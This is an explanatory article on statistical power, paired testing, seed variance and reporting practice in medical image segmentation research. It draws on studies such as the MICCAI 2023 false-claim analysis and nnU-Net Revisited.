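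Cao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient transformer integration in nnU-Net for liver tumor segmentation*, compared a modified nnU-Net with the standard 2D version on 42 patients from outside the training collection. The mean Dice scores were 0.279 and 0.240, and each network's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.039 ran from 0.003 to 0.075, which implies that the per-patient differences had a standard deviation of about 0.12. Testing each network on a separate group of 42 patients would have given an interval from about −0.07 to 0.15.

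### Twenty patients and a two-point gain

Suppose A beats B by 2 points on average, and the standard deviation of the per-patient differences, s_d, is 6 points. With 20 patients, the standard error of the gain is 6/√20, or 1.34 points, so the gain is 1.49 standard errors above zero. If the networks were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would turn up in about 15% of such tests (p = 0.15). Researchers usually call a result significant only if this probability is below 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points, so A may be slightly worse than B or almost 5 points better.

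Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a gain that really exists. For a true gain of d, the number of patients that gives 80% power is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s_d / d)²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a result needs for significance. Adding 0.84 raises the share of studies that reach significance from half to 80%. For a 2-point gain and s_d = 6, n is 71.

| Standard deviation of the differences | 1-point gain | 2-point gain | 4-point gain |
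|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 71 | 18 | 5 |
| 6 points | 283 | 71 | 18 |
| 10 points | 785 | 197 | 50 |

Using Student's t distribution adds about two patients to each figure. If A and B were tested on different patients and the scores had a standard deviation of 10, each network would need 393 patients to detect a 2-point gain.

A study with 20 patients has only about a 29% chance of detecting the 2-point gain. The observed gain must reach 2.8 points to be statistically significant, so every study of this size that finds a significant gain will overstate the true one.

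Some clinical studies calculate the sample size they need in advance. *Clinical Evaluation of Deep Learning for Tumor Delineation on 18F-FDG PET/CT* calculated that a paired test would need 64 patients to detect a gap of 0.05 in Dice with a standard deviation of 0.14. *Radiologist-Level Performance by Using Deep Learning for Segmentation of Breast Cancers* planned for a similar gap, 0.80 against 0.75, and calculated that it needed 246 scans for 85% power. It seems to have used the spread of the network's own scores instead of the spread of the differences, which ignores the benefit of pairing.

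The choice of test also matters when patients are few. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, so one extreme patient can't dominate. Cao and colleagues had chosen it in advance, and it gave p = 0.055, while a paired t-test on the same data gave p = 0.035. They kept to the Wilcoxon result and did not claim superiority. *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026) points out that with five patients, the Wilcoxon p-value can't fall below 0.0625 even if the new method does better on every patient, and it treated its top methods as tied.

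### How many published claims are secure?

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues estimated how often published gains could be due to chance. They examined 126 classification and 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80% of the papers claimed that a new method beat earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test.

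The team could model 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers. These had a separate test set, gave its size, and reported accuracy or Dice scores for at least two methods. For each, the team calculated the probability of a false claim, which is the probability that the second-ranked method is really at least as good as the first, given the reported results. It can't exceed 50%, because the first-ranked method did score higher. For segmentation the formula is

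probability of a false claim = T(−d × √n / s_d)

where d is the reported gap, n is the number of test images, and T(x) is the share of Student's t distribution that lies below x. In the 20-patient example the probability is about 8%, half of the p-value.

| | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Median test set | 62 images | 500 images |
| Median gap between the top two methods | 0.01 (Dice) | 0.01 (accuracy) |
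| Papers with a false-claim probability above 5% | 53% | 86% |
| Papers with a false-claim probability above 30% | 25% | 58% |

The 53% figure means that about half of the segmentation papers hadn't tested enough images to rule out chance by the usual standard, not that their claims are false. A paper with a 6% probability of a false claim counts towards it just as one with 50% does. According to Christodoulou and colleagues, detecting a gap of 0.01 would need roughly 620 test images for segmentation, about ten times the median, and roughly 4,000 for classification, at least eight times the median.

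Segmentation did better despite its smaller test sets because a Dice score carries more information than a right-or-wrong answer, which is also true when a team measures a single model. Christodoulou and colleagues attribute the extra information to the many voxels behind each score, although these are far from independent. *Designing image segmentation studies* (Gibson, Hu and colleagues, 2017) includes a factor for the correlation between voxels in its formula for the number of images a comparison needs.

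Comparing two segmentation networks can take fewer images than comparing two classifiers because the per-image differences can vary much less. Suppose two classifiers are right on 80% and 79% of images, and both are right on the same 67%. They disagree on a quarter of the images, and each disagreement is a difference of 100 points, so the standard deviation of the differences, s_d, is 50 points. Over 500 images, the standard error of the mean difference is 2.2 points. Two segmentation networks with an s_d of 8 points have a standard error of 1.0 point over only 62 images.

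### What the model has to assume

The formula needs s_d, which comes from scores for each patient, and the papers rarely give enough to calculate it. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated missing standard deviations from each paper's mean Dice score. For ρ, they used a public competition in which 19 methods had segmented the same ten sets of scans. The median was 0.67, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.44 to 0.82. For a typical paper with a 1-point gap and 62 test images, the probability of a false claim depends heavily on both guesses:

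| Correlation ρ | Scores with a standard deviation of 10 points | Scores with a standard deviation of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 23% | 36% |
| 0.67 | 17% | 31% |
| 0.82 | 10% | 26% |

All six values are above 5%, which fits the team's finding that its overall conclusion held under both higher and lower assumptions. The estimate for any single paper is much less certain.

The assumed correlation may be too low for many papers. A new method is often a modified version of its closest rival, so the two probably make more similar mistakes than unrelated competition entries do. In the liver tumour comparison, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.9. A higher correlation would make the claims safer than the model suggests.

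Other assumptions make the claims look more reliable than they are. The formula treats every image as independent, although several may come from one patient. It also does not account for tuning on the test set, and it treats large gains and losses as equally plausible before the test. If most new methods bring no real improvement, more of the claims will be false than the formula indicates.

### Lucky training runs

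These calculations compare two trained networks, but papers usually claim that one method of training or designing networks is better than another. The same method would have produced a different network with a different random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training cases. Neither these calculations nor the intervals that André and colleagues studied account for this variation.

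If a team trains each method k times, the variance of the measured gap is roughly

variance = s_d² / n + 2 × s_run² / k

where s_run is the standard deviation of the true mean score between training runs. More test patients shrink only the first part. If s_run is 1 point and the team trains each method once, the second part alone gives the gap a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A 2-point gain would then remain inconclusive with any number of test patients.

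In *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation*, Dice scores from five training runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.005 on images from the collections used for training. The standard deviation was 0.014 on one outside collection and 0.020 on another. The seed therefore affected the scores more on unfamiliar images, where hospitals most need to know which method is better.

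Part of the variation in accuracy between seeds is test-set noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) trained many networks on small photographs of everyday objects. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best seeds passed 95%. But after long training, networks that did well on one half of the test images did hardly better than average on the other half. Picking the best seed therefore raises the published score but hardly improves the network.

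A biased choice of seeds can also reverse a ranking. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Heavily Imbalanced Lesion Segmentation* trained each method with five seeds and found that the results overlapped widely. Comparing one method's best seed with its rivals' worst could change the conclusion. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* acknowledges that its 2-point Dice gain, from a single run, is within the range that changing the seed alone can produce.

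Rankings aren't always this fragile. Lüth and colleagues compared ways of choosing patches to label, running every experiment with four seeds. Leaving out one seed at a time changed the overall ranking little. The better and worse groups of methods stayed recognisable, though this doesn't show that the order within each group was stable.

Repeating the training on the same patients also doesn't show how much the result depends on which patients were chosen. Castelo and colleagues trained on eight random training sets, and even for the liver, which is easy to segment, the mean scores differed by up to almost one Dice point, about the size of the typical published gain.

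*Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) shows how to include several of these sources of variation. It trains each model with three seeds, averages each image's scores over the seeds and bootstraps the paired results. It also resamples the seeds for some intervals, and in further checks it resamples whole videos or people instead of single images. Three seeds are enough to reveal a large spread but too few for a test across seeds. *A Systematic Multi-Dataset, Multi-Seed Evaluation of Preprocessing Strategies* notes that a Wilcoxon test on three runs can never reach p < 0.05.

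### Weak opponents

A significant result can still mislead if the older method was badly set up. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) retrained many recent networks under equal conditions on six datasets, and most failed to beat the original nnU-Net from 2018. One network's gains had been attributed to a new type of layer, but the same network without that layer scored within 0.3 Dice points of the full version on every dataset.

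BTCV, one of the six datasets, has only 30 abdominal scans. A method's score on it varied more between the five cross-validation folds than average scores varied between methods. Papers had still relied heavily on BTCV as evidence for new designs.

Which model does better may also depend on where the test patients come from. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared an adapted general-purpose model with U-Nets that they had tuned and trained from scratch. The adapted model did better on all eight external test sets, but it was no more accurate on data from the training source when the full training set was available.

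### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

*Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) found that 54.8% of the 221 segmentation papers at MICCAI 2023 reported no measure of variability, and only one gave a confidence interval. Newer evidence from surgical AI suggests little change. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked 46 papers from MICCAI 2023 and 89 from MICCAI 2025, and found one paper with confidence intervals in each year. The median test set shrank from 22 videos to 10 between the two years.

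Reinke and colleagues also found that, on 2,231 video frames from ten operations, the correct confidence intervals for the Dice score were 2.3 times as wide as those calculated by treating frames from the same operation as independent.

### A real gain that doesn't matter

A very large test can make a trivial gap statistically significant. *Detection-Guided ROI-Constrained Diffusion for Weakly Supervised White Blood Cell Segmentation* compared two versions of a method on 2,063 images. The more elaborate version's Dice score was 0.0075 lower, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁸¹. The p-value was calculated as if the images were independent, because complete patient identifiers weren't available.

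*Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* therefore also reports an effect size, the mean difference divided by s_d. It doesn't depend on the number of patients, but it measures consistency, so a tiny gain can have a large effect size if it is very consistent. The effect size for the white blood cells is about 0.4, which sounds respectable. The raw difference is easier to judge, especially in units that clinicians use, such as millimetres, gray or missed tumours.

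Gibson and colleagues recommend using clinical or technical requirements to set the smallest difference worth detecting before the study. This threshold also helps interpret results that aren't significant. In the 20-patient example, the interval from −0.8 to 4.8 points doesn't show that the networks are equally good. If a clinic would switch for a 3-point gain, the study is too small to show whether it should. But if network A is faster or cheaper, and the clinic would accept a loss of up to one point, the same 20 patients are enough to support choosing A.

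A gain can also be real and still leave a network unfit for use. In a planned secondary analysis, Cao and colleagues found that their modified network detected 24 of 84 medium-sized liver tumours and missed the other 60, while the standard network detected 16 (p = 0.021).
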